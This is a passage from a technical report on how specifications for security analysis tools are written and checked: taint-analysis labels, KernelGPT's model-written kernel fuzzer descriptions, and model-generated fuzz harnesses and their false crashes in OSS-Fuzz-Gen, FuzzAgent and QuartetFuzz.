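Proof can still reduce the number of judgments people have to make. If everyone agrees that running a system command is dangerous, and an analyzer proves that a library function passes its argument to such a command, then that argument is a sink too. The dangerous behavior in Log4j was in the code before anyone reported it, so an analyzer with complete summaries and a sink for loading remote code could in principle have found it. But someone still has to decide which basic operations are dangerous, and to whom.

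Source labels depend even more on facts outside the code. A configuration file is trustworthy if only the server's owner can edit it, but not if customers can upload their own, and the call that reads it looks the same either way. CodeQL leaves it to users to decide whether to trust such files, and GitHub recommends the remote-only default for codebases in which only network requests can carry tainted data. The Apache Kylin false alert came from the same kind of mistake, in that case about who could send the request.

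Chiang and colleagues deal with changing threats by separating what a method does from whether it is dangerous. Each method gets a functional category, and short rules combine the categories:

```
sensitive-info-leak:  source     CREDENTIALS
                      sink       LOG_WRITE
                      sanitizer  CRYPTO_ENCRYPT

command-injection:    source     NETWORK_REQUEST_READ
                      sink       COMMAND
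                      sanitizer  COMMAND_ESCAPE
```

To cover Log4Shell, an analyst could add a rule with `NETWORK_REQUEST_READ` as the source and Log4j's methods in `LOG_WRITE` as the sink, without relabeling any methods. The categories are closer to facts about code, so tests or program analysis could check at least some of them, but people still decide the rules.

Security experts at Amazon label the first few methods in each category, and a conventional machine-learning classifier then finds similar methods from their names and how programs use them. Chiang and colleagues report precision above 90% in every category. With the larger specification, the analyzer produced about twice as many findings on a large collection of code, and 73% of them were true positives.

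## KernelGPT: describing system calls for a kernel fuzzer

Kernel fuzzers mostly don't have to determine which inputs to trust, because any program can make system calls with any arguments. A fuzzer can therefore treat every argument as untrusted and needs no list of sources, but it still needs a description of valid calls.

Syzkaller, Google's kernel fuzzer, gets this knowledge from descriptions written mostly by hand. It has reported over 14,000 findings to the public kernel mailing lists since 2016, according to *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026).

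The `ioctl` call, which programs use to control devices, needs the most description. It takes a command number and usually a pointer to some data. Each driver defines its own commands and data layouts, and no central list of them exists. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (Bommarito, 2026) found 337 source files that handle `ioctl` calls in one build of Linux and decoded 1,289 commands.

### A description and how it can go wrong

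Yang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *KernelGPT*, had GPT-4 write descriptions from the kernel's source code. This is a shortened version of one for the device mapper, a driver that presents physical disks as virtual ones:

```
resource fd_dm[fd]
openat$dm(..., "/dev/mapper/control", ...) fd_dm
ioctl$DM_LIST_DEVICES(fd fd_dm, cmd const[DM_LIST_DEVICES],
                      arg ptr[inout, dm_ioctl])
dm_ioctl {
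    version    array[int32, 3]
    data_size  int32
    ...
}
```

The first line defines a resource, a value that one call produces and another needs. Here `openat` returns an `fd_dm` and `ioctl` requires one, so Syzkaller has to open the device before it sends a command. `DM_LIST_DEVICES` selects the command, and `dm_ioctl` gives the layout of the data.

The constant `DM_LIST_DEVICES` stands for 3,241,737,474. This number encodes the direction of the data, its size (312 bytes), a driver code and the command number, 2. The driver extracts the 2 before it looks up the command. SyzDescribe, an older tool that infers descriptions with fixed rules, put the extracted 2 in its description instead of the full value. It also got the device's file name wrong, so Syzkaller couldn't even open the device.

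A wrong constant isn't always fatal, because Syzkaller sometimes changes constants itself. A post on its mailing list, *How syscalls work*, mentions this as a nuisance for people who want to test a particular interface.

SyzDescribe also described the data as a plain string of bytes, with no `data_size` field. The driver used this field to decide how much memory to allocate and didn't check whether the amount was reasonable, a bug now catalogued as CVE-2024-23851. If the description includes the field, Syzkaller can easily try extreme values there. Otherwise it has to change the right four bytes by chance. A description that left out only `data_size` would also put the fields right after it in the wrong place.

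### Reading a driver in stages

KernelGPT finds the functions that handle calls with a simple pattern search. GPT-4 then works out which commands each driver or socket accepts, how their data is laid out, and which calls return values that other calls need. (A socket is the kernel's interface for network communication.)

The relevant code is often spread over many functions, so GPT-4 can list other functions for KernelGPT to fetch. For the device mapper, GPT-4 was first given a function that only passed its arguments to `ctl_ioctl`, and it listed `ctl_ioctl` as unknown. KernelGPT then fetched `ctl_ioctl`, where GPT-4 identified one command and a call to `lookup_ioctl`, the next function to fetch. By default, KernelGPT stops after five rounds.

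The staged approach helped a lot with large drivers. For `kvm`, which runs virtual machines, GPT-4 described 71 calls when it worked in stages but only 42 when it received all the code in one prompt. Syzkaller then reached 15,605 basic blocks (stretches of code without branches) with the first set of descriptions and 5,457 with the second.

KernelGPT checks the finished descriptions with two of Syzkaller's own tools. One, syz-extract, generates a small C program that includes the kernel's headers and prints the value of each constant, as Syzkaller's *syscall descriptions* explains. A constant that GPT-4 invented therefore causes an error. The tools also catch faulty syntax, undefined types and some mismatched dependencies. KernelGPT sends each error message back to GPT-4 with the faulty description and the relevant source code, and asks for a repair.

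Yang and colleagues ran KernelGPT on 141 drivers and sockets for which Syzkaller lacked at least one description. The descriptions passed these checks immediately for 85 of them and after repair for another 42. The descriptions for the other 14 never passed.

These checks can't tell whether a description matches the driver. A wrong file name passes, and so does a real constant in the wrong place or a description that omits half the commands. One of the paper's own examples appears to contain an error of this kind. The C structure holds a count followed by a list of devices:

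```c
struct vfio_pci_hot_reset_info {
    int32 count;
    struct vfio_pci_dependent_device devices[];
};
```

Yang and colleagues use this example to show that GPT-4, unlike a rule-based tool, identified `count` as the number of devices. But GPT-4 described `devices` as a pointer to a list stored elsewhere, whereas the C code stores the list directly after `count`. The description is valid in Syzkaller's language, so nothing in it would cause the tools to reject it.

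### Accuracy, coverage and bugs

KernelGPT produced descriptions of 532 new calls in under five hours, for $34 in model fees. Syzkaller already had descriptions of 3,903 calls, and SyzDescribe could add only 146. The paper first appeared in January 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers checked 313 of the new descriptions by hand, covering 45 drivers that Syzkaller hadn't described at all. Three had the wrong command value and nine had wrong types, so about 96% had neither error. The paper's figure of 93.3% is the share of drivers with no missing calls (42 of 45). The researchers don't say how many calls were missing from the other three, so recall for individual calls is unknown.

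They then ran Syzkaller for 24 hours with each of three sets of descriptions and repeated the test three times. The table shows averages.

| Descriptions | Basic blocks reached | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Syzkaller's own | 204,923 | 16.0 |
| Syzkaller's and SyzDescribe's | 201,634 | 13.7 |
| Syzkaller's and KernelGPT's | 209,673 | 17.7 |

KernelGPT's descriptions increased total coverage by only 2.3%. With them, Syzkaller reached about 20,500 blocks that it hadn't reached with its own descriptions, which implies that it missed roughly 15,700 that it had reached before. Some of the difference is due to chance, since fuzzing runs vary, but Syzkaller also has less time to test the old calls when it spends some on new ones.

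The gain was larger when Syzkaller tested one driver at a time. Across 28 drivers, it reached 18% more blocks with KernelGPT's descriptions than with the hand-written ones and 22% more than with SyzDescribe's. On ten sockets, coverage was 19% higher than with the hand-written descriptions, but the average number of crashes fell from seven to six.

The new descriptions exposed 24 previously unknown bugs. Kernel developers confirmed 21 of them and had fixed 12 by the time the paper was published, and 11 received CVE numbers. Seven of the bugs were in drivers or sockets that Syzkaller already partly described. For example, Syzkaller had a description for receiving messages on the RDS network socket but none for sending them, and the sending code contained an out-of-bounds array access.

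KernelGPT had exposed several bugs in the CEC driver, and syzkaller's developers asked for its description of the driver. The description covered 12 calls and 47 data fields, and they merged it after changing one word. An earlier attempt to contribute SyzDescribe's output had led to long discussions but no merge, partly because its arbitrary names made mistakes hard to spot. GPT-4's readable names made its work easier for people to check, which matters because the automatic tools check so little. According to syzkaller's documentation in December 2025, all its descriptions were still manually written, so model-written ones had evidently not become routine.

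### What a wrong description costs

A kernel has to withstand any system call a program makes. If GPT-4 describes a driver incorrectly and Syzkaller crashes the kernel with a malformed structure as a result, the crash usually comes from a real kernel bug. A wrong library harness, by contrast, can cause a crash even when the library has no bug.

Errors in descriptions therefore mostly reduce coverage. Hao, Pu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SyzSpec* that a detailed description with some mistakes is better than none. Syzkaller can abandon inputs that reach no new code, but it can hardly produce a complicated system call argument without a description. Their claim may have limits, since total coverage in the table above fell slightly when SyzDescribe's descriptions were added.

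Bugs missed this way can stay hidden for a long time. Of the 24 bugs KernelGPT found, 17 were in drivers and sockets that Google's continuous fuzzing had long loaded without any description. But a fuzzer records which code it has reached, so if a description has the wrong file name, anyone who looks at the coverage can see that the driver's code is almost entirely untested. A taint analyzer usually gives no such sign that a specification is wrong.

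A real kernel bug isn't necessarily a security vulnerability. Some commands work only for a user with administrator rights, who can already do almost anything to the machine. The kernel's developers generally don't treat a bug that only such a user can trigger as a vulnerability. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel's documentation, problems outside the threat model are still worth reporting, but developers handle them as ordinary bugs.

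Bommarito found that 50 of the 337 files with `ioctl` handlers check for such rights in a way that puts them outside the threat model. Another six belong to experimental drivers, which the threat model also excludes. The other 281 have no such check, but file permissions, which the census doesn't resolve, may still keep ordinary users from opening some of their devices. The device mapper requires administrator rights for its commands, yet its missing size check received a CVE number, so a CVE number doesn't mean that an ordinary user could exploit the bug.

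The bugs also vary in severity. Eleven of KernelGPT's 24 were memory leaks, warnings, hangs or possible deadlocks, which can be more serious than they look. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 fixed Linux bugs that Google's fuzzing had reported. About a quarter of the reports showed only a mild symptom such as a warning or a hang, and in 10.8% of those cases, the fix changed code that matters for memory safety.

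### Newer systems

KernelGPT's evaluation left out drivers that need particular hardware. *StepStone* (Zou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on drivers for graphics processors (GPUs), and it did much worse. Its descriptions of NVIDIA's driver, which has 1.25 million lines of code, referred to more than 60 types that it hadn't defined, and the researchers gave up on repairing the descriptions. It described only a small part of the `ioctl` interface in AMD's driver because the commands were in a table of functions that KernelGPT never showed to the model.

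*A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) concludes that methods based on language models can't handle indirect calls, in which a program chooses the function to call while it runs. This seems too strong, since the device mapper looks up its functions in a table and KernelGPT described 18 of its calls. The model must be given the table, however, and KernelGPT didn't always find it.

StepStone has OpenAI's o1 describe the functions in GPU libraries such as CUDA, without using the driver's source code. It does this because programs normally use a GPU through these libraries, which have good documentation. Syzkaller calls the library functions, which make the system calls. On NVIDIA's driver, StepStone reached roughly three times as many basic blocks as SyzDescribe, and on AMD's about twice as many as KernelGPT. It found 11 new bugs, all in NVIDIA's driver.

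Zou and colleagues checked descriptions of 50 functions from each of four libraries against the documentation. Wrong types were the most common error, at 3.6% to 6.1% across the libraries. Value ranges were wrong in at most 2.6% of cases, and dependencies in at most 0.9%. The paper presents these as shares of functions, but one wrong function in 50 would be 2%, so a rate such as 0.3% must be a share of smaller items, probably arguments. If 5% of arguments have the wrong type and errors are independent, a function with five arguments has about a 23% chance of having at least one wrong type.

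They also measured how much coverage depends on these details. With basic descriptions of CUDA, the fuzzer reached just over 15,000 blocks in 24 hours. Adding the missing dependencies raised this to about 20,000, and also adding the permitted values of flags gave a larger gain, to about 25,000.

But a less accurate description is sometimes better for finding bugs. StepStone ignores documented limits on arguments such as sizes, because an illegal size may expose a missing check.

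SyzSpec, which doesn't use a language model, is a strong alternative. It runs a driver's code with symbols in place of actual values and records the conditions that each path imposes on those symbols. Hao and colleagues tested it on ten drivers and one other part of the kernel. SyzSpec's descriptions gave better coverage than Syzkaller's hand-written ones on six of the 11, worse coverage on three and similar coverage on two. Analyzing each target took between eight minutes and 17 hours. In a month of fuzzing, Hao and colleagues found 86 previously unknown crashes but could not reproduce 57 of them, which makes those bugs much harder to diagnose. They did not compare SyzSpec with KernelGPT.

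Some newer work uses language models to write test programs as well as descriptions. *SyzHarness* (2026) uses them to write small harnesses that reproduce kernel bugs, working from the patches that fix those bugs. Nogikh, who works at Google, and Wang have a model write starting programs for Syzkaller that target code it has barely reached. This raised coverage of the kernel's USB code from 12% to 19%, and the starting programs have led to more than 150 new, reproducible bugs. The method also reached about 16% of a random sample of 500 places that Syzkaller had never reached. Nogikh and Wang say that fuzzers struggle to reach deeply nested code even with exact descriptions, so better descriptions alone would probably leave much of the kernel untested.

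## OSS-Fuzz-Gen: harnesses that break a function's assumptions

A library harness is also a specification, because it contains its author's beliefs about a function's arguments, setup and call order. If one of these beliefs is wrong, the harness can cause a false crash, meaning one that doesn't come from a bug in the library.

### Random bytes in place of an image

Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, give an example from LibRaw, a library that reads raw photos from digital cameras. This function, shortened here, decodes one plane of an image:

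```cpp
int LibRaw::crxDecodePlane(void *p, uint32_t planeNumber) {
    CrxImage *img = (CrxImage *)p;
    for (int row = 0; row < img->tileRows; row++)
        for (int col = 0; col < img->tileCols; col++) {
            CrxTile *tile = img->tiles + row * img->tileCols + col;
            CrxPlaneComp *comp = tile->comps + planeNumber;
            // read the plane's data using tile and comp
        }
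}
```

The function treats whatever `p` points to as a `CrxImage` and checks nothing. A harness for it looks like this:

```cpp
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    FuzzedDataProvider provider(data, size);
    auto planeNumber = provider.ConsumeIntegralInRange<uint32_t>(0, 3);
    auto length = provider.ConsumeIntegralInRange<size_t>(0, 2048);
    auto buffer = provider.ConsumeBytes<uint8_t>(length);
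    RawProcessor.crxDecodePlane(buffer.data(), planeNumber);
    return 0;
}
```

`FuzzedDataProvider` cuts the fuzzer's bytes into values of the requested types. The harness compiles because `p` can point to anything, but it passes random bytes where the function needs an image object. If the buffer is very short, the function reads past the end of the buffer. If it is longer, some of the random bytes serve as the address in `tiles`, and the program crashes when it reads from that address. LibRaw's own code prepares the object before it calls `crxDecodePlane`, so neither crash could happen in normal use.

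A harness that always built a perfect image would also be wrong, because it could miss real bugs. An attacker can't choose the address in `tiles` but can put strange values in a photo, and some of those values may end up in the object. Ideally, the harness would produce exactly the objects that LibRaw could build from some file. Whoever writes the harness therefore has to work out what an attacker controls, as someone labeling sources for a taint analyzer does.

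### How researchers first judged model-written harnesses

Google (2023) announced that language models could write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. The resulting system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, at first stopped as soon as a harness compiled, and people then checked by hand whether it was valid. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are They?*, judged harnesses for 86 functions from C projects by a stricter procedure:

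1. The harness must compile.
2. In one minute of fuzzing, it must reach new code without crashing. OSS-Fuzz had already tested these functions heavily, so a crash within a minute was probably the harness's fault.
3. If the harness does crash, the researchers compare the crash with real bugs that they found by running the existing harnesses for ten CPU-days.
4. If it doesn't crash, tests written by hand for that particular function check that the harness really tests it.

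The last step matters because a harness can run for hours and test almost nothing. For example, some harnesses used the fuzzer's bytes as a file's name instead of its contents. The library then keeps failing to open files that don't exist, and the fuzzer reports no bugs. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each harness called the function it was meant to test. For 29 of the 86 functions, they also had to check where the fuzzer's data went (8 functions), whether the harness called other necessary functions (16), or whether it had set up something like a running server (5).

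In the best setup, GPT-4 produced at least one effective harness for 78 of the 86 functions, with up to 40 attempts at each. A person still had to pick out the effective harnesses, and the researchers warn that without the last two steps, false crashes would have overwhelmed the results. They later added automatic checks and repairs to OSS-Fuzz-Gen for harnesses that fail at run time.

The study also indicates that example code is a better source than documentation for the rules for calling a function. Adding example code to the prompt roughly doubled the number of functions solved, while adding documentation hardly helped. The graph library igraph, for instance, deliberately aborts on malformed input unless the caller replaces its error handler, so a harness that leaves the handler in place crashes constantly. The function's declaration doesn't show this, but some of igraph's own unit tests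 replace the handler.

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still sometimes defined a fake version of the target function inside the harness, which then compiled and ran without testing the real one. Given little context, DeepSeek V3.2 did this in 24 of the 61 harnesses that passed the other checks, and GPT-5-mini in 10 of 56. With examples of how programs use the function, GPT-5-mini's count fell to 5 of 70, but DeepSeek's was still 23 of 70. The paper's system, HarnessAgent, rejects any harness that defines a function with the target's name, but this check wouldn't catch a fake version of a helper function.

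### Google's agents and their crashes

OSS-Fuzz-Gen has since become a group of agents. The Prototyper writes a first harness, which the system compiles and runs. The Coverage Analyzer suggests ways to reach more code, and the Crash Analyzer uses a debugger to decide whether a crash comes from the program or the harness. The Enhancer uses their findings to revise the harness. The cycle repeats until the agents classify a crash as a real bug, coverage stops growing, or the system reaches its limit.

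The agents work on functions that existing harnesses barely reach. Projects in OSS-Fuzz usually have harnesses for their public functions already, so most of the remaining gaps are in internal functions. An internal function often relies on its callers to reject bad input, and a harness that calls it directly skips those checks, which raises the risk of false crashes. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), discussed in the next section, therefore favors public interfaces.

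OSS-Fuzz-Gen has found 30 previously unknown bugs, according to Amusuo and colleagues, and Google (2024) credits model-written harnesses with discovering a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. But false crashes greatly outnumber the real bugs. In tests between July and September 2025, OSS-Fuzz-Gen made ten attempts at each of 1,555 functions from 336 projects and ran each harness for five minutes. It recorded 4,835 crashes, of which 3,390 (70%) were marked as false.

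The Crash Analyzer did this marking, not people, so the 70% is a model's estimate. Amusuo and colleagues don't report how often the Crash Analyzer was right. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the harnesses, so a misunderstanding of a function could affect both the harness and the verdict. The crash count also depends on the setup, since one misunderstanding can cause a crash in several of the ten attempts.

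### Better constraints, almost as many crashes

Amusuo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a Function Analyzer agent that studies the target function and its callers before the Prototyper starts. It lists constraints of four kinds:

- how to create each input;
- which values an input may have;
- how inputs relate to each other, such as a pointer and its length;
- which functions the harness must call before and after the target.

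For `crxDecodePlane`, the agent found that the first argument must be a valid `CrxImage` initialized by `crxLoadRaw`, that the harness must call `crxSetupImageData` first, and that `planeNumber` must be less than the number of planes in the image. The faulty harness broke the first two rules and could satisfy the third only by chance.

The 4,835 crashes come from a run that already used these constraints. Without them, OSS-Fuzz-Gen recorded 5,080, so the constraints removed only 4.8% (2.6% to 8.1% across three sets of functions). The share of crashes marked as false hardly changed. Coverage also fell by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

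The harnesses themselves had improved much more than this. The researchers checked about 900 harnesses from each run on the first set of functions:

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all constraints respected | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Harnesses that respected every constraint | 38.9% | 63.1% |
| Crashes marked as false, first set | 1,307 | 1,249 |

The share of harnesses that broke at least one constraint fell by about 40%, from 61.1% to 36.9%, but false crashes fell by only 4.4%. If broken constraints had caused most of the false crashes, the two should have fallen by about as much.

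The main reason seems to be that the constraints covered too little code. Amusuo and colleagues examined 20 crashes that occurred despite the constraints. Twelve were in other functions that the harness called, which the Function Analyzer had not analyzed. Another four were in functions one or two levels below the target. In three cases the constraints were incomplete, and in one the Coverage Analyzer had suggested a change that violated a constraint. Fixing one call can also add others for which the agent has no constraints. For example, a harness for `crxDecodePlane` that follows the advice has to call `crxSetupImageData`, which has its own requirements. Better harnesses may also run long enough to crash somewhere else.

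The sample is small, however, and the Crash Analyzer had marked half of the 20 crashes as real bugs, which correct constraints wouldn't necessarily prevent. It is also unclear how accurate the constraints were. Gemini judged whether the harnesses respected them, but a harness can respect incorrect constraints, and the researchers reviewed Gemini's judgments for only five functions.

### Could a caller trigger the crash?

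The second remedy comes after fuzzing. When the Crash Analyzer attributes a crash to the program, a Crash Validation agent looks for a way to trigger it in normal use. It identifies the conditions that caused the crash, finds the function's callers and checks whether they could create those conditions, starting from the project's entry points, which are non-test functions that nothing else in the project calls.

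The validator dismissed 57%, 65% and 61% of the remaining crashes in the three sets. The paper's introduction gives a range of 57% to 61%, which omits the 65%. Overall, the validator dismissed 1,696 of 2,785 crashes. This total seems to combine both runs, since each run left only about 1,450 to 1,500 crashes for the validator. Out of every 100 crashes, the Crash Analyzer dismisses about 70 and the validator another 18, which leaves about 12 for people to read.

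Amusuo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the dismissed crashes were caused by real bugs. They reviewed 20 of the validator's analyses by hand and considered 10 reliable. In five of the others, the validator had misidentified where the crash happened, often because the Crash Analyzer had given it a poor explanation. An unreliable analysis can still reach the right verdict, so the review doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong. But if just 5% of the 1,696 dismissals were mistaken, the validator would have dismissed about 85 crashes caused by real bugs.

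The researchers also ran the validator three times on each of 200 crashes. It gave the same verdict every time for 137 of them, and nearly all of those verdicts were "false crash". The researchers treat this consistency as a sign of accuracy, but an agent that dismissed every crash would also be consistent. Switching to a shorter prompt without the step-by-step guidance changed the validator's conclusions in 60% of cases.

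Some disagreements were about what callers might do. In one, the validator first concluded that a user could set a variable to zero and later assumed that no user would. In another, three public functions could trigger the crash, but one analysis dismissed it because the project's own code always called them correctly.

The paper's example of a correct dismissal has a similar problem. The function `flexbuffers::GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer is at least two bytes long. The validator dismissed the crash because the program `flatc` verifies the buffer first. But `GetRoot` is also a public library function, and another program might call it without verifying the buffer. Whether the missing check counts as a bug depends on what the library requires of its callers, which can't be determined from `flatc` alone.

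The two new agents together add only about 9% to the model fees, which come to roughly 94 cents per harness. Bad reports also waste maintainers' time, which is a more serious problem. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that even real findings from OSS-Fuzz add to maintainers' workload. According to SC Media, Google eventually wants its agent to report vulnerabilities to maintainers with less human review. A validator whose analyses are reliable half the time seems a poor basis for that, although models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably do better.

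### False-crash rates for other generators

Other systems report very different rates, largely because they count different things.

| System | Crashes counted | Judged genuine | Harnesses removed before the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 49 | 33 (67%) | Those that misbehaved in validation or reached too little code |
| HarnessAgent | 58 | 15 (26%) | Those that crashed within a minute |
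| CKGFuzzer | 199 | 11 (6%) | Those that did not compile |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen with constraints | 4,835 | 1,445 (30%), by a model | None; agents revise harnesses between runs |

PromptFuzz asks a model to combine a library's public functions in new ways. Its 67% rate excludes more than 10,000 programs that its validation discarded because they crashed, leaked memory or failed in other ways. The rate also depends on what counts as a bug. PromptFuzz's developers judged 30 of the first 44 crashes (68%) to be valid bugs. Eight of the others happened because a library function returned a null pointer after an error and the harness passed it to another function. The developers argue that the second function should have checked for this, so they don't count these eight as false positives and report an accuracy of 86%.

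*CKGFuzzer* (2024) treats such cases the opposite way. Its model counts a crash as library misuse if the harness passed a bad pointer that the library didn't check, or if the cause is unclear. It attributed 168 of the 199 crashes (84.4%) to misuse. The researchers inspected a 10% sample of these and agreed with every verdict. This directly checks for wrongly dismissed bugs, but the sample had only about 17 crashes, so the true error rate could still be as high as 16%. Of the 31 crashes that the model reported as bugs, only 11 were real bugs.

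HarnessAgent's 43 false crashes came from about 1,850 harnesses for 11 projects, and every harness had first survived a minute of fuzzing. Most of the mistakes were calling an internal function before the library was in the right state, freeing memory that the library still owned (or failing to free the harness's own), or passing an invalid argument such as a wrong buffer size. Yang and colleagues also tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen separately with GPT-5-mini, and it produced an acceptable harness for about 55% of 243 functions in three attempts. HarnessAgent did so for 88% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ ones.

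Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *FuzzAgent*. They ran several generators on the same 20 libraries with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, and judged the reported bugs by hand. Three of the generators couldn't handle all 20 libraries.

| System | Bugs reported after filtering | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 5.6% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 0.3% |
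| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 0.9% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 79.7% |

OSS-Fuzz-Gen found no bugs in this test, and PromptFuzz's precision was under 6%, down from 67% in its own evaluation. Three of PromptFuzz's developers also worked on FuzzAgent, so inexperience with the tool can't explain the drop. But this test used newer versions of the libraries, in which maintainers had presumably fixed many of the bugs that PromptFuzz and other tools had found. If a generator's harnesses cause 20 false crashes in a library and expose 40 real bugs, precision is 67%. If only two real bugs are left to find, the same harnesses have a precision of 9%. Precision therefore depends partly on how thoroughly other people have already tested the library.

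### Looking inside the running program

Lyu and colleagues also examined why a model misclassifies crashes. One false crash was in libaom, an AV1 video library. The harness chose between two image formats, I420 and I444, but always allocated memory for I420, which stores color at a lower resolution. When it chose I444, the encoder read past the end of the color data.

The crash happened many calls deep inside libaom, so it looked like a bug in the library. PromeFuzz gave its model the harness, the call stack and a summary of the rules for the encoding function. The summary was correct and the harness followed every rule in it, but the harness broke a rule about the memory layout of each format, which the documentation describes elsewhere. The model wrongly classified the crash as a library bug.

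Lyu and colleagues classified all 315 of PromeFuzz's false reports in this way. In 239, the verdict depended on values that exist only while the program runs. In another 55, the model hadn't received the relevant rule. In the remaining 21, the model had enough evidence but misread it. This suggests that a stronger model given the same information would still make many of these mistakes.

FuzzAgent therefore reproduces each crash in a debugger and records the values of the relevant objects. In the libaom case, the recorded format is I444, but the buffers are sized for I420. An agent then looks for the rules that apply to those values, including rules for functions that weren't running during the crash. If it can't tell whether the harness broke a rule, it collects more evidence before deciding.

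This procedure still let through 26 false reports. In 12 of them, the agent hadn't found the relevant rule in the documentation, and in eight it had drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers excluded the other six after hearing from maintainers. When they replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with the newer GLM-5.2, the agent correctly rejected 14 of the 20 reports in the first two groups. They didn't rerun it on the 102 real bugs, however, so some of this gain could come from the newer model being more likely to reject any report. They also don't report a manual check of the crashes that FuzzAgent had dismissed as harness errors.

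Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. The evidence is even stronger for seven of the 21 bugs found in libaom, which can be triggered by giving the library's own tools a crafted file or command-line argument. No harness is involved, so the cause can't be a harness that calls a function incorrectly. Amusuo and colleagues suggest adding the same test to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which would build the complete program and look for an input that crashes it. A crash would confirm the bug, but failing to find one wouldn't rule it out, because the right input may be hard to find.

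## QuartetFuzz: checking harnesses before fuzzing begins

The systems in the previous section mostly detect a faulty harness after it has crashed. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, by Sheng, Chen and colleagues, describes QuartetFuzz, which checks harnesses for mistakes before they are used. This requires a definition of correctness that demands more of a harness than compiling, surviving a minute of fuzzing and reaching new code.

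### Four conditions

The harness's own code must be free of bugs. A harness for HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text, was missing an asterisk, so it read the memory that held the pointer to the fuzzer's data instead of the data itself. Adding the asterisk raised line coverage about 29-fold.

The harness must also follow the library's calling rules. One harness for the graphics library cairo created an image and then called two functions that work only on PDF files. This put the image into an error state, so cairo's painting function returned early and the code under test never ran.

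The third condition is that a harness must use public entry points. The image library libpng has an internal function, `png_handle_IHDR`, that processes a PNG file's header. A harness that calls it directly can create a state that no PNG file could produce, and a crash in that state is of no use to an attacker. Calling internal functions is acceptable only if a harness that calls only public ones can reproduce the same crash.

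Finally, the target must be worth testing. A harness that sends every input to a logging helper can meet the other three conditions and still find nothing, however long it runs. QuartetFuzz requires that the chosen function can reach the feature's core code and that the reachable code includes risky operations, such as copying or freeing memory.

The line between the first two conditions is blurry. This excerpt comes from a harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes YAML files:

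```c
if (copy_event(&events[event_number++], &event)) {
    yaml_event_delete(&event);
    goto delete_parser;
}
yaml_emitter_emit(&emitter, &event);
```

The helper `copy_event` returns 1 if it succeeds, but the harness treated 1 as a failure, so it stopped after the first event and never called the emitter it was supposed to test. Adding one `!` raised the number of branches reached from 166 to 2,479. FuzzingBrain, the team behind QuartetFuzz, classifies this mistake as a broken calling rule, while the paper lists it as faulty logic.

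### Two conditions as formulas

Let T(b) be the library calls, with their arguments, that harness H makes for input b. Let replay(T(b)) be the same calls in a fresh process without the harness. In slightly simplified form, the first two conditions are:

```
1.  ∀ b₁, …, bₙ :
      (∀ i : replay(T(bᵢ)) causes no memory error)
        ⇒  H(b₁); …; H(bₙ) causes no memory error or leak

2.  ∀ b, ∀ f called in T(b) :
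      the calls in T(b) that concern f  ∈  allowed(f)
```

During fuzzing, a harness handles a series of inputs in one process. The first formula requires this series to run without errors if the library can handle the calls for each input separately. A harness that doesn't reset a global variable between inputs could violate this.

In the second formula, allowed(f) is the set of permitted call sequences for function f. For the imaginary configuration library at the start of this report, allowed(`config_parse`) would include `config_new, config_parse, config_free` but not `config_parse, config_free`. A call sequence outside the set is a violation even if nothing crashes.

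The first formula is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. If the harness passes a bad pointer to the library, the replay crashes too, so the formula doesn't attribute the crash to the harness. It also misses a harness that causes no errors but tests nothing. It is too strict about leaks because only its second half checks for them, so a leak in the library counts against a correct harness. The second formula has a more basic problem: nobody has a complete list of the permitted sequences.

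Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that source code alone can't determine whether the formulas hold, and they call their framework a starting definition. In practice, QuartetFuzz replaces the two formulas with 16 checks that are more concrete, eight for each condition.

### Attacking its own harness

QuartetFuzz applies the conditions in reverse order, because perfecting a harness for the wrong target would waste effort. One agent chooses up to five features per project, such as parsing a PNG image. A second agent works out the calling rules from header files, existing callers and tests, and must cite a file and line for each rule. Both agents run on Claude Opus 4.6.

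For ICU, a library for international text, the second agent's report listed which pointers an object frees when the program destroys it. QuartetFuzz used this report to write a harness that exposed a real bug. If the library stopped partway through creating the object, it later freed pointers it had never set.

A third agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the harness, gets it to compile and then tries to expose its faults, a step Sheng and colleagues call **adversarial probing**. The agent rereads the harness, guesses which of the 16 checks it is most likely to fail, and writes an input to expose each suspected fault. QuartetFuzz runs each input under a debugger, which shows whether the harness called particular functions, or under memory checkers, which report illegal accesses and leaks.

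Suppose a library function needs at least 16 bytes. The agent can send three bytes, and if the debugger shows that the harness still called the function, the harness lacks a size check. The agent sends two different inputs in a row to look for data left over from an earlier run.

| What settles the check | Checks |
|---|---|
| Memory checkers | Leaks; use of freed memory; leftover data; buffer limits; valid arguments; cleanup |
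| Debugger | Input reaches the target; minimum size; setup order; object life cycle; return values; outside resources such as open files |
| Call graph | Every called function exists in the library |
| The model's reading of the code | Undefined behavior; fake copies of library code; calls that must or must not occur together |

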